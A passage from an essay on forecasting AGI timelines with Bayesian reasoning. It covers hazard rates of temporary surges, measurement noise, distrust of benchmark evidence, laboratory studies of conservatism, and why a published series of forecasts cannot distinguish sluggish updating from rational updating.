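| Equal to the gap | 1.65 | 6 |
| One and a half times the gap | 1.25 | 14 |
| Twice the gap | 1.13 | 24 |

When the error doubles, a rational forecaster takes four times as long to recognize the new rate. This takes at most six months when the error is half the gap and six years when it is twice the gap. In the third row, a quarter of noisy growth has the same likelihood ratio, 1.25, as a quarter of survival in the two-hypothesis model.

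The second row matches a historical case. Edge and colleagues report that the standard deviation of annual US productivity growth was about as large as the shifts in its trend in the early 1970s and mid-1990s. At that ratio, a Bayesian with one observation a year would need about six years to become confident of a shift. Economists in the 1970s took about five years to grasp the full size of the slowdown.

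Noise about whether the surge is still going on also slows learning about whether it will last, because measurement error can hide the end of a burst. Suppose the forecaster with a prior of 0.30 and a hazard of 0.2 faces a measurement error as large as the gap, and each quarter's measured growth happens to equal the faster rate exactly. The probability of a lasting regime then rises to 0.32 after one quarter, 0.42 after four and 0.62 after eight, compared with 0.35, 0.51 and 0.72 when everyone can see the surge. The mean date after eight quarters is 2033.0.

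The noise also slows the forecaster's return to later dates. If measured growth falls back to the slower rate in the ninth quarter, the probability drops only to 0.55 and the mean date moves about six months later. The probability falls below 0.30 again only after four slow quarters in a row. Without noise, the forecaster would have returned to 2038 immediately. Someone who moved their date earlier over eight fast quarters and then puts off revising after a single slow one may look attached to early dates, but is behaving rationally under this model.

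Statistical tests for a change in trend face the same difficulty. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems and human experts, fits separate trend lines before and after each release date that has at least three models on either side. It then picks the date at which two lines improve most on the fit of a single line. On one measure, the trend changed in December 2025. On a second measure, the best break fell on the same date, but a series with no break would have produced an equally large improvement 12% of the time, so the analysis keeps a single trend.

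A forecaster should not treat the second result as evidence against a change. A p-value of 0.12 means the data do not rule out a single trend at the usual threshold, but a Bayesian can revise without reaching a threshold. If the data are twice as probable with a break as without one, the odds of a break should double, whether or not the test is significant. A forecaster who waits for significance and then revises all at once will have revised too little until then.

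### Choosing the prior, the hazard and the noise

The next table shows how the mean date in the two-hypothesis model depends on the forecaster's prior and hazard. The first row uses the numbers of the forecaster above, and each other row changes one of them.

| Prior on a lasting regime | Hazard of a burst | Mean date at the start | After four quarters | After eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
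| 0.30 | 0.2 | 2035.6 | 2033.9 | 2032.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 2037.2 | 2036.3 | 2034.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 2034.0 | 2032.3 | 2031.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 2035.6 | 2034.8 | 2034.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 2035.6 | 2031.9 | 2030.3 |

Compared with a forecaster whose prior is 0.30, one who starts at 0.50 is a little less than four quarters of evidence ahead, and one who starts at 0.10 is about six quarters behind. These gaps stay the same for as long as the surge lasts, because each quarter multiplies every forecaster's odds by 1.25. The prior has little effect on how far the date moves in total over two years, which is between 2.4 and 3.4 years in the first three rows.

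A rational forecaster revises faster if they assign a higher hazard, meaning a higher probability each quarter that a temporary surge will end, because each quarter the surge continues is then stronger evidence that it will last. At a hazard of 0.1, each such quarter has a likelihood ratio of 1.11, and the forecast AGI date moves by 1.6 years over two years. At 0.4, the ratio is 1.67 and the date moves by 5.3 years. Someone who says the current surge is a fad that will be over by summer should therefore make a large revision if it isn't.

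Few forecasters would be confident of a single hazard. Suppose a burst is equally likely to be short-lived, with a hazard of 0.4 per quarter, or long-lived, with a hazard of 0.1. The average hazard starts at 0.25, so surviving the first quarter favors a lasting regime by a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Most short-lived bursts end early, so a burst still running after two years is almost certainly long-lived, and the likelihood ratio for the ninth quarter is only 1.13. After eight quarters, a forecaster with this uncertainty gives a lasting regime a probability of 0.66, while one certain of a hazard of 0.25 would give it 0.81. An observer who knew only the initial average hazard would call the lower figure conservatism.

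This kind of learning can be very slow when several features of a process are unknown. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, find that Bayesian forecasters who start with reasonable but mistaken beliefs about long-run behaviour can take many decades to correct them.

The hazard may also change predictably over time. Some people argue that recent gains came from scaling up new training methods that began with very small budgets, and that the gains will slow when those budgets can no longer grow so quickly. A forecaster who believes this, and thinks the budgets can keep growing quickly for at least a year, should expect the surge to last that long under either hypothesis. Four more fast quarters are then no evidence for a lasting regime, so its probability stays at 0.30 for the first year. If the hazard is 0.5 a quarter after that and the surge continues,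 the probability rises to 0.46, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.87 over the second year. With a constant hazard of 0.2, it would rise gradually from 0.30 to 0.72 over the two years.

People seem to be poor at adjusting their speed to the hazard, even when they know it. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, showed 40 people a series of balls drawn from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, the process might switch permanently to a mostly blue urn, and participants knew both the chance of a switch and the contents of the urns. After each ball they stated the probability that the switch had happened. If s is the chance of a switch before each draw, the Bayesian answer is:

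new odds = (old odds + s) / (1 − s) × likelihood ratio of the ball

The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the likelihood ratio of a blue ball from 1.5 to 9. Participants behaved as if the 2% chance were about 3.4% and the 20% chance were 10%. Their updating exponent was 1.78 for the least informative balls and 0.78 for the most informative. They therefore underreacted most when switches were common and the balls informative, and came closest to overreacting when switches were rare and the balls uninformative. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people attend to the signal but neglect the system that produced it.

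Their participants were looking for the start of a new regime, whereas the forecaster here is asking whether one will end. If the habit carries over, a forecaster who believes the hazard is 0.2 but acts as if it were 0.1 will update each quarter by a likelihood ratio of 1.11 instead of the correct 1.25. The resulting updating exponent of 0.47 is within the range that Edwards reported for bags of chips, and it is conservatism in the strict sense.

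The third choice is the type and amount of noise. The table of waiting times assumes errors in each quarter's growth that never reverse. But if a strong model slips from March to April, growth looks too low in the first quarter and too high in the second, and the level of ability by the summer is unaffected. If the errors are in the level of ability, and the forecaster knows the starting level, the levels predicted by the two growth rates move further apart each quarter while the error stays the same size. The forecaster then needs three quarters instead of six to tell the rates apart when the error equals the gap between them, and four instead of 24 when it is twice the gap. Koopman's slides describe a model that allows for both errors in the level and changes in the slope, which suits AI benchmarks better than either extreme.

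Some errors don't average out with more data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's time horizons from its data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as equal progress could mistake rapid progress through this easy range for a surge, and the later return to the usual pace for the end of the surge. More data of the same kind would make the forecaster more confident in this mistaken reading.

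Even a long series leaves a range of possible rates of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale built from 38 benchmarks. Its 95% interval for the pace of the best models corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon every 3.4 to 5 months.

Solving Muth's formula for q, the ratio of permanent to transitory shock variance, gives the belief about noise that makes a given revision speed rational. The gain K is optimal when q equals K²/(1 − K). A Bayesian forecaster who thinks permanent shocks have about 1% of the variance of transitory ones would therefore move their estimate of the trend by 10% of each surprise. If they thought the two variances were equal, they should move it by 62%, and moving it by only 10% would be severely conservative.

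## How doubt about the evidence slows a rational forecaster further

The forecasters in the previous section doubted whether a surge would last, and some had noisy measurements, but all of them assumed that the measurements were relevant to the question. A real forecaster may suspect that a benchmark score rose because the test questions leaked into the training data, or because the AI got better at test-like tasks but not at ordinary work. In either case the score would have risen whether or not progress had sped up. Such a forecaster doubts the score's signal reliability, which is how well it distinguishes the hypotheses people use it to judge.

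A forecaster can have either doubt without the other. One may be sure that AI ability has started to double every four months but still expect the old rate to return, while another may think that any real speed-up would last but doubt that this one is real. Each further quarter of the surge reduces doubt about whether it will last, but may do little to reduce doubt about whether it is real if the new evidence comes from the same benchmark.

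### Updating on evidence one only partly trusts

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out how a Bayesian should update when the evidence may not come from the process that someone has described. Call the described process σ. It gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis. The person's trust, τ, is the probability they give to σ being the process at work. If it is not, they think that some other process, ρ, produces the results. They should then apply Bayes' rule to a mixture of the two:

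probability of a result = τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

Suppose the people who built a benchmark say that a result has a probability of 0.5 in a lasting regime and 0.05 in a burst. A forecaster thinks this description has a probability of 0.7 of being right. If it is wrong, the forecaster thinks the result has a probability of 0.3 under either hypothesis, so the result is not evidence about the surge.

lasting regime: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44

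burst: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.125

The likelihood ratio is 0.44/0.125, or about 3.5, compared with 10 if the forecaster trusted the evidence completely. A forecaster who starts with a 30% probability of a lasting regime should therefore move to 60% instead of 81%. This follows Bayes' rule, because the mixed probabilities are the forecaster's own likelihoods, but it looks like conservatism to an observer who takes the benchmark's description at face value.

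If the result is ten times rarer under σ, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005, and everything else is unchanged, the likelihood ratio with complete trust is still 10. For the doubtful forecaster, the probabilities become 0.125 and 0.0935, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the probability of a lasting regime rises only from 30% to 36%.

The result also changes the forecaster's trust, which rises if the result was more probable under σ than under ρ and falls if it was less probable. The first result lowers trust from 70% to 59%. The rarer one lowers it to 13%, because a faulty measurement is now a much more likely explanation. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money. A relative's message is worrying, but an acquaintance's is probably a scam, because acquaintances rarely ask for money.

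### How to tell distrust from a fixed discount

A person with a fixed updating exponent of 0.55 also treats a ratio of 10 as if it were 3.5, but does so no matter how rare the result is, because the exponent acts only on the ratio.

| Probability of the result under σ (lasting regime, burst) | Complete trust | Updating exponent of 0.55 | Trust of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.05 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
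| 0.05, 0.005 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

In the middle two columns, scaling all of a result's probabilities by the same factor leaves the person's conclusion unchanged. Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity. They prove that someone who gives up homogeneity but keeps the other properties of Bayesian updating that they list must behave as if updating on the mixture. The well-known non-Bayesian rules they review, including Grether's exponents, all keep homogeneity and give up something else.

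An experimenter can therefore test for distrust by describing two processes with the same likelihood ratio, one that produces the result often and one that produces it rarely, and checking whether people revise their beliefs equally. If they revise less after the rare result, a fixed exponent cannot explain the difference. With enough such answers, an analyst can estimate both τ and ρ.

The test assumes that τ and ρ stay the same when the described process changes. Noor and Yang point out that this assumption can fail, since people may judge a source's honesty by what it claims about itself. The test also needs stated likelihoods, which AGI forecasters lack.

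When ρ carries no information, as in the example, the person always moves less than the described process calls for. If the description is correct, they also drift, on average, towards what they already believed. Take a forecaster who is 90% sure that a surge is a burst, and a quarterly result that is good 80% of the time in a lasting regime and 20% of the time in a burst. With a trust of 0.7 and an alternative process that gives good results half the time, a good result lowers the probability of a burst to 79%, and a bad one raises it to 96%. With complete trust, these would be 69% and 97%. If the description is correct and 90% was a sound starting point, the forecaster's probability of a burst after the result averages 91%. Noor and Yang find this drift whenever the described process is more accurate than the suspected one under both hypotheses.

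### Many results from one source

A forecaster who distrusts a benchmark usually has the same doubt about all its results. If the questions leaked, the leak affects both this quarter's models and next quarter's. More results average out the random errors described in the previous section, but not this shared doubt.

Suppose a sound benchmark shows a strong result in 80% of quarters in a lasting regime and 40% in a burst, while a leaked benchmark shows one in 90% of quarters in either case. The forecaster thinks any given benchmark has a 20% chance of having leaked, and starts with a 30% probability of a lasting regime. The table gives the probability of a lasting regime after a run of strong results.

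| Strong results in a row | Complete trust | A different benchmark each time | The same benchmark each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 76% | 56% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 52% |

If each result comes from a different benchmark, the forecaster's doubts about them are separate, and evidence still accumulates, but more slowly. If all the results come from one benchmark, the first few raise the probability of a lasting regime, the fifth adds nothing, and later ones lower it slightly. After eight results, the forecaster thinks it 68% likely that the benchmark has leaked. One strong result on a new benchmark would then raise the probability of a lasting regime from 52% to 64%, while another on the old benchmark would not raise it.

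*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies the same effect with a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time, whatever the pot's origin. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests, then falls towards 50% as more positives follow. In a second example, witnesses pick a suspect out of police line-ups. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

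How fast repeated results lose their value depends on how likely the suspected fault is to produce them. In the first example above, a faulty measurement gave the result only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a sound one in a lasting regime, so repeating the result makes a fault less likely. The second result from the same source multiplies the odds of a lasting regime by 2.0, and the third and each later one multiply them by about 1.7. Each new result therefore still adds evidence, though far less than the factor of 10 it would add if the forecaster trusted the source completely.

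Repeated results from one source can be stronger evidence than results from separate sources. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) compares two positive reports from one instrument with one report from each of two independent instruments, where each instrument is either perfectly reliable or random. If an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a random instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time, two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while reports from two instruments raise it to 77%. A random instrument would seldom be positive twice, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works. Separate instruments give stronger evidence when the chance of reliability is high, or when a random instrument would often give positive reports.

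All of these examples treat a faulty source as worthless, an assumption that *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticizes in earlier models. A leaked benchmark may still help distinguish better models from worse ones if better models also memorize better. Gunn and colleagues consider a test that becomes less accurate but not useless. As positive results accumulate, confidence first falls, because the weaker test now seems to be in use, and then rises again once there are enough results from it. A forecaster using such a test would be right to update more slowly during a surge and faster later.

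### Distrust in the laboratory

Some of the apparent conservatism in the chip experiments may have been distrust. Experimenters told participants that they were drawing chips at random, but often they were not. In some studies, experimenters could find a chip of the colour they wanted by touch.

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argue that participants had reason to treat the experimenter as not fully reliable. They tested the idea with a simulated participant that assumes the experimenter shows a red chip 60% of the time when a random draw would have been red and 40% of the time when it would have been blue. The simulated participant sees ten red chips in a row and updates by Bayes' rule after each one.

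This participant is conservative throughout. With bags that are 70% one colour, a red chip is 2.33 times as probable from the red bag as from the blue bag, but the participant treats it as 1.17 times as probable. The simulation also reproduces two findings of Phillips and Edwards: conservatism is greater when each chip is more informative, and it stays constant as chips accumulate. Corner and colleagues say the same holds for any experimenter who is more likely to show red after a red draw than after a blue one.

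The match is closer in direction than in size. The implied updating exponents are nearly equal, at 0.20 for a 60% bag and 0.19 for a 70% bag. A participant who thought the experimenter was right 77% of the time would have an exponent of 0.52 with the 70% bag, as Edwards's participants did. But the same participant would have exponents of 0.54 with a 55% bag and 0.46 with an 85% bag, where Edwards measured 1.42 and 0.32. No amount of this kind of distrust produces an exponent above 1, so it cannot explain why people overreact to weak evidence.

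The simulation also gives each draw its own, independent chance of being misreported. Corner and colleagues concede that this is arguably the wrong model, since every chip comes from the same experimenter, but say a participant who does not know the purpose of the experiment has no better one. If a single doubt about the experimenter applied to all the draws, the first chips would count almost fully, but no amount of evidence could move the odds beyond a certain limit, whatever the prior. This is close to the pattern in Du Charme's experiment, where students revised correctly until they had moved some way from their starting odds.

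Others had long suspected that laboratory conditions affected the results. Corner and colleagues cite Herbert Kelman's 1967 warning that routine deception was making participants suspicious. They also cite a 2004 study in which McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle added a parameter for how far people believed the experimenter's description of a memory or choice task. Answers that had looked irrational fitted the revised model. *Experiments in the laboratory and the real world*, from the early 1970s, reported that many researchers already thought conservatism depended heavily on the situation, and that it had narrower implications for real decisions than its discoverers had claimed.

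Some evidence also suggests that distrust is only part of the explanation. Fan and colleagues found that people made opposite errors in inference and forecasting when given the same information, whereas distrust of that information should have dampened both responses. Phillips's student journalists ignored most letter pairs but not all, whereas someone who doubted the experimenter would have discounted every pair. However, Noor and Yang cite an experiment by E. Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in the process described to them.

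Corner and colleagues proposed a direct test: let participants draw the chips themselves and see whether conservatism disappears. A similar change had already reduced people's apparent neglect of base rates in another task. Corner and colleagues' paper doesn't include such an experiment, so it shows that distrust could produce conservatism, but not how much of the observed conservatism came from distrust.

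### When no available model is right

So far the doubtful forecaster has had a specific alternative in mind. A forecaster may also be wrong in a way they have not thought of, and then underreacting to evidence can help even though it breaks Bayes' rule.

*Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) compares two traders who bet on a repeated event. Both consider only two models, one in which the event happens 40% of the time and one in which it happens 70% of the time. The true rate is 50%. One trader follows Bayes' rule. After each observation, the other moves only a fifth of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. This is the conservative updating described earlier, with a weight of 0.8 on the prior.

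The Bayesian ends up certain of the 40% model, because it is the closer of the two, and predicts 40% from then on. The conservative trader never becomes certain. Runs of events pull the trader's prediction towards 70% and runs of non-events pull it back, and it spends most of its time between 40% and 60%, closer to the truth than the Bayesian's. In this example, the Bayesian loses all their wealth to the conservative trader in the long run, as long as the trader moves less than two-thirds of the way each time.

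If one of the two models is right, both traders learn it and survive. Massari proves a limit on how much accuracy the conservative trader can lose on any sequence of events. With even priors and a step size of one fifth, the probability the conservative trader gives to the whole sequence is always at least 1/32 of the probability the Bayesian gives it, however long the sequence is.

An AI forecaster may be in this position if they consider only two possibilities, a burst after which growth returns to its old rate and a lasting regime at the new rate, because growth could settle somewhere in between. An observer who recognized the forecaster's conservatism and moved the forecaster's predictions of quarterly growth to the Bayesian answer could make those predictions worse.

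The result holds only if the true rate lies between models on a short list, and a Bayesian who considers every rate between 40% and 70% avoids the problem. Massari replies that a Bayesian who is certain the list contains the truth sees no reason to extend it, and that learning from a continuous range is slower. The result also concerns predictions of an event that recurs indefinitely. AGI arrives once, so more accurate predictions of quarterly growth do not guarantee a more accurate arrival date.

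### What distrust must predict

There are so many good reasons to update slowly that distrust of the evidence could be used to excuse any forecast. The conservative forecaster described earlier believed that a fast quarter had a probability of 90% in a lasting regime and 40% in a burst, but updated by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.25. They could explain this by saying that they had only 50% trust in the measure of progress and thought a faulty measure would show a fast quarter 60% of the time. The probability of the measure showing a fast quarter is then 75% in a lasting regime and 50% in a burst, a ratio of 1.5. If the doubt covers the measure as a whole, this explanation matches all eight revisions exactly.

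Noor and Yang accept that an analyst who explains away apparent errors needs "discipline". They argue that the claim that someone is rational despite appearances should have consequences that further data can check. Here it does, because the two accounts imply different responses to a slow quarter after the eight fast ones. The probability of a lasting regime should fall from 90% to 70% for the person who doubts the measure, and to 78% for the one with an updating exponent of 0.5.

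In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) describes the same problem in science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams blamed an unseen planet instead of Newton's theory, and astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. In Gershman's account, blaming an auxiliary assumption can be rational, depending on how probable the alternative explanation was beforehand and how well it predicts the data.

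He illustrates this with a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be the main hypothesis and a the auxiliary assumption, and suppose that a result is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Then:

P(h given the result) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure of a burst and 90% sure that a benchmark is sound, and the benchmark then gives a result that a sound benchmark could not give during a burst. The probability of a burst should drop to 19%. If the forecaster had been only 50% sure of the benchmark, it should drop to 54%. The formula already accounts for the result lowering the forecaster's trust in the benchmark, which falls from 90% to 73% in the first case. A forecaster who was 90% sure of the benchmark beforehand and afterwards defends a 54% probability of a burst has changed their assumptions to protect their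 conclusion.

A forecaster who wants to discount a result because they distrust the measure therefore has to state, before the result comes in, how far they trust the measure and how probable the result would be under each hypothesis if the measure were faulty. They also have to say which other results would share the fault, since that determines how much the next quarter's result should count. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) adds, from the philosophy of science, that changing an auxiliary assumption improves a theory when the change predicts new observations or explains old anomalies without adding much complexity. For example, if test questions leaked, scores should be lower on fresh questions. If the scores hold up, the forecaster should make the revision they had held back.

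A forecaster has to apply the same discount to welcome and unwelcome results. If the forecaster has 50% trust in the benchmark, and a faulty benchmark would show fast quarters 60% of the time, a slow first quarter should halve the odds of a lasting regime. With complete trust, it would divide them by six. A forecaster who dismisses the benchmark while it rises but cites it in full as soon as it stalls is using two values of τ.

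## Why a single series of forecasts cannot decide between the two

An observer can check a forecaster for conservatism if the forecaster has stated a prior, a hazard and a degree of trust in the evidence. Most forecasters publish only a series of dates or probabilities, which is not enough for this check, even when every revision goes the same way. Such a series can look like bad updating, since anyone who could see where the forecast was heading should have moved it there at once.

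### The argument that predictable revisions are a mistake

Yudkowsky, who named the conservation of expected evidence, has expressed this view. He wrote on Facebook that a slightly better Bayesian spends their life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", having made the same updates six years earlier, after which their own beliefs follow a random walk. He wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of what the Metaculus forecast will be in three years might be saner than the current one.

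Gregory Lewis replied in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022) that conservation of expected evidence requires only that the mean of a probability's future values equal its current value. A forecaster can therefore expect many small moves in one direction and a rare large move in the other.

The forecaster with a prior of 0.30 on a lasting regime and a hazard of 0.2 has an 86% chance of raising the probability of a lasting regime to 0.35 over the next quarter and a 14% chance of lowering it to 0. A surge that lasts two years therefore produces eight small revisions towards earlier dates.

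Suppose this forecaster goes straight to 0.72, the probability they would reach after eight more quarters of surge. In the 42% of cases in which the surge lasts that long, they will seem to have foreseen it. In the other 58%, they will have put 72% on a regime that does not exist. Their average squared error on whether the regime lasts would be 0.39, compared with 0.21 if they stay at 0.30.

Gregory Lewis makes a similar point about people who seem to anticipate the crowd. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and someone else gives each 99%. Nine happen, and each time the crowd moves towards the bolder forecaster. But the bolder forecaster has a worse Brier score (a measure of squared error), 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180.

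The likely direction of the next revision depends on the current probability. Gregory Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who, in January 2022, thought Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Since the evidence so far favours Macron, the next piece probably will too, and might raise the forecast to 63%. An unfavourable piece would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. For the expected change to be zero, favourable news has to be twice as likely as unfavourable news. Only someone near 50%, or someone forecasting a quantity with a roughly symmetrical distribution, should expect a symmetrical random walk.

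The drift looks even more regular in hindsight. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, two hypotheses each start at 50%, and the expected probability of the true one after the next observation is 60%. The forecaster doesn't know which one is true, so their own expectation for each stays at 50%. In the surge example, the next quarter will certainly raise the probability of a lasting regime to 0.35 if the regime is real, and will lower it to 0.28 on average if it is not.

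### Deadlines and the passage of time

Some forecasts drift down simply because time passes without the event happening. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not arrived yet, has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then 65%. If it has not arrived after one year, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline falls to 61%. It falls to 41% after five years and 10% after nine. The forecaster has a 39% chance of correctly revising the forecast down nine years in a row.

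A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year always expects an average wait of ten years, so every year without AGI moves the expected date one year later. This forecaster can rationally say for a decade that AGI is ten years away.

An observer therefore has to allow for elapsed time before judging the size of a revision. If there were no other news, a year without AGI would lower this forecaster's probability of AGI by the original deadline from 65% to 61%. A forecast that stays at 65% therefore reflects evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of AGI by the deadline. During a surge, new evidence raises the probability while time passing without AGI lowers it, so a small published revision towards an earlier date can reflect a larger response to the evidence.

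### Whether drift is evidence of sluggishness

Some readers of Gregory Lewis's essay replied that a one-way drift is still evidence, though not proof, of sluggish updating. Sluggish updating is common among forecasters, and sluggish forecasters produce runs of revisions in the same direction more often than sound ones. One reader guessed that such runs on Metaculus were twice as likely to come from sluggish forecasters as from sound ones, but admitted making the number up. Under that guess, someone who started with even odds would put the probability of sluggishness at 67%.

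The argument holds for one kind of sluggishness, in which a forecaster absorbs each piece of news over several quarters and so keeps revising after the news has stopped. Suppose the surge ends visibly after four quarters, when the mean date is 2033.9. A Bayesian moves to 2038 at once. A forecaster who closes half the remaining gap each quarter publishes 2036.0, then 2037.0, then 2037.5.

A low updating exponent makes each revision smaller but doesn't change its direction, so a forecaster with a low exponent and a Bayesian with the same beliefs move their timelines earlier or later in the same quarters. The direction of the revisions therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. Any evidence of conservatism has to come from the size of the revisions, which also depends on what the forecaster believes about bursts.

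### A Bayesian who publishes the same forecasts

Take a conservative forecaster who starts at 0.30, believes the hazard is 0.2 and has an updating exponent of 0.5. Each quarter the surge survives should multiply their odds on a lasting regime by 1/0.8, or 1.25. They multiply by the square root of 1.25, which is 1.118. A Bayesian multiplies by 1.118 if they believe that a burst survives each quarter with a probability of 1/1.118, or 0.894. That is a hazard of 0.106. In general, a conservative forecaster with exponent c and hazard h matches a Bayesian whose hazard h′ satisfies:

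1 − h′ = (1 − h)ᶜ

| Quarters the surge has lasted | Bayesian, hazard 0.2 | Conservative, hazard 0.2, exponent 0.5 | Bayesian, hazard 0.106 | Mean date for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2035.6 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2035.4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2035.2 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2034.8 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2033.9 |

The conservative forecaster and the Bayesian with the lower hazard publish exactly the same forecast every quarter, however long the surge lasts. Their forecasts also match when the surge ends, because both believe that a lasting regime never ends, so both fall to 0. Yet after eight quarters, when both publish 0.51, an observer should correct only the conservative forecaster's number, to 0.72.

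All that the series reveals is the factor of 1.118, and many combinations of exponent and hazard produce it.

| Updating exponent | Hazard the forecaster believes in | Average length of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 0.106 | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 months |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 8 months |

A forecaster who overreacts badly but thinks bursts last for years publishes the same forecasts as one who barely reacts and thinks bursts end within months. To tell them apart, an observer has to know how long the forecaster thinks bursts last, which may differ from how long they actually last.

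The match holds even when good and bad news are mixed. The conservative forecaster in the earlier example, who gave a fast quarter a probability of 90% in a lasting regime and 40% in a burst, multiplies the odds by 1.5 after a fast quarter and by 0.41 after a slow one. A Bayesian who puts those two probabilities at 81% and 54% makes the same updates, whatever the order of fast and slow quarters. A slow quarter can distinguish the conservative forecaster from one who distrusts the measure in a particular way, as in the previous section, but it cannot rule out every Bayesian.

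### Which sequences of beliefs Bayes' rule allows

Economists have proved general versions of this result. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) showed that any behaviour, including apparent excessive stickiness, is consistent with Bayesian updating if researchers do not restrict what participants may believe about the experiment. A laboratory test of Bayes' rule therefore also tests what participants think the experimenter is doing. Bayes' rule has testable implications once the experiment limits those beliefs, for example by generating the information in front of the participants.

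With two hypotheses, the condition for a match with rational learning is that the prior lies strictly between the lowest and highest probabilities the person could hold next. One forecaster's record shows only one of those probabilities each quarter. If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.32, the condition requires only that some other result would have lowered it below 0.30, and an observer never sees what the forecaster would have reported after that other result.

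In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) imagines an analyst who sees the exact beliefs of a large group of identical people before and after each receives a signal, and who knows how often each signal really occurs. The analyst does not know what the people think the signals mean or how often they expect each one. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the people initially give each a nonzero probability, any distribution of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule.

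In Molavi's example, everyone starts by giving a hypothesis a 50% probability. A quarter of the people then rise to 80%, and the rest become certain. Nobody's probability falls, but everyone could still have used Bayes' rule correctly if they had wrongly believed there was a 44% chance of another signal, which never came, that would have disproved the hypothesis.

| Signal | Chance they gave it | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | How often it occurred |
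|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31% | 80% | 25% |
| Conclusive | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Unfavourable | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Average, by the chances they gave | | 50% | |

During a surge, the unfavourable signal is the end of the surge. Until it comes, a whole panel of forecasters can keep moving towards earlier dates, even for two years, so their agreement does not show that they are updating too slowly. Molavi also proves that the familiar test, whether later probabilities average out to the earlier one, characterizes Bayesian updating only if people have correct beliefs about how often each signal occurs. Without that assumption, the average may drift upwards only because people expected more bad news than they got.

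*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) restates the condition: it is enough that the prior contains a grain of the average later belief, meaning that the prior is a mixture of that belief and some other distribution. In the surge example, the prior of 0.30 is a mixture with 86% weight on the later belief of 0.35 and 14% on a belief of 0. When the range of possible answers has no upper limit, as with dates, the condition rules out a later distribution with heavier tails than the earlier one. For example, a forecaster could not begin with almost no probability on the far future and end with a long, slowly thinning tail. But forecasters usually report only a few percentiles, which give little information about the shape of the tail.

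### What the published series leaves out

Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, identify the missing information. They describe a forecaster by an updating rule, which gives the new probability after each possible result, and a belief forecast, which gives how likely the forecaster thinks they are to arrive at each new probability. An updating rule alone usually fits many Bayesian models of the evidence, but the rule and the belief forecast together fit at most one, apart from differences that have no effect on beliefs.

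A Bayesian model fits both a forecaster's probabilities and their predictions of their own future probabilities if two conditions hold. The predictions must average to the current probability, and each future probability they consider possible must be one their updating rule can produce. A conservative forecaster at 0.30 moves to 0.32 if the surge continues and to 0 if it ends. With a stated hazard of 0.2, the chance that it continues is 86%. If they know how they will update, their expected probability is 0.86 × 0.32, or 0.28, which breaks the first condition. If they wrongly believe they will follow Bayes' rule, they expect to reach 0.35 or 0, which averages to 0.30. But if the surge continues they move to 0.32, which they had ruled out, and this breaks the second condition.

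The same updating rule is Bayesian only if the forecaster believes the surge has a 92.6% chance of continuing. The remaining 7.4% all comes from the 70% chance of a burst, so the implied hazard is 0.074/0.70, or 0.106, as before. Published dates alone don't show whether the forecaster gives the surge an 86% or a 92.6% chance of continuing, so the observer has to ask.

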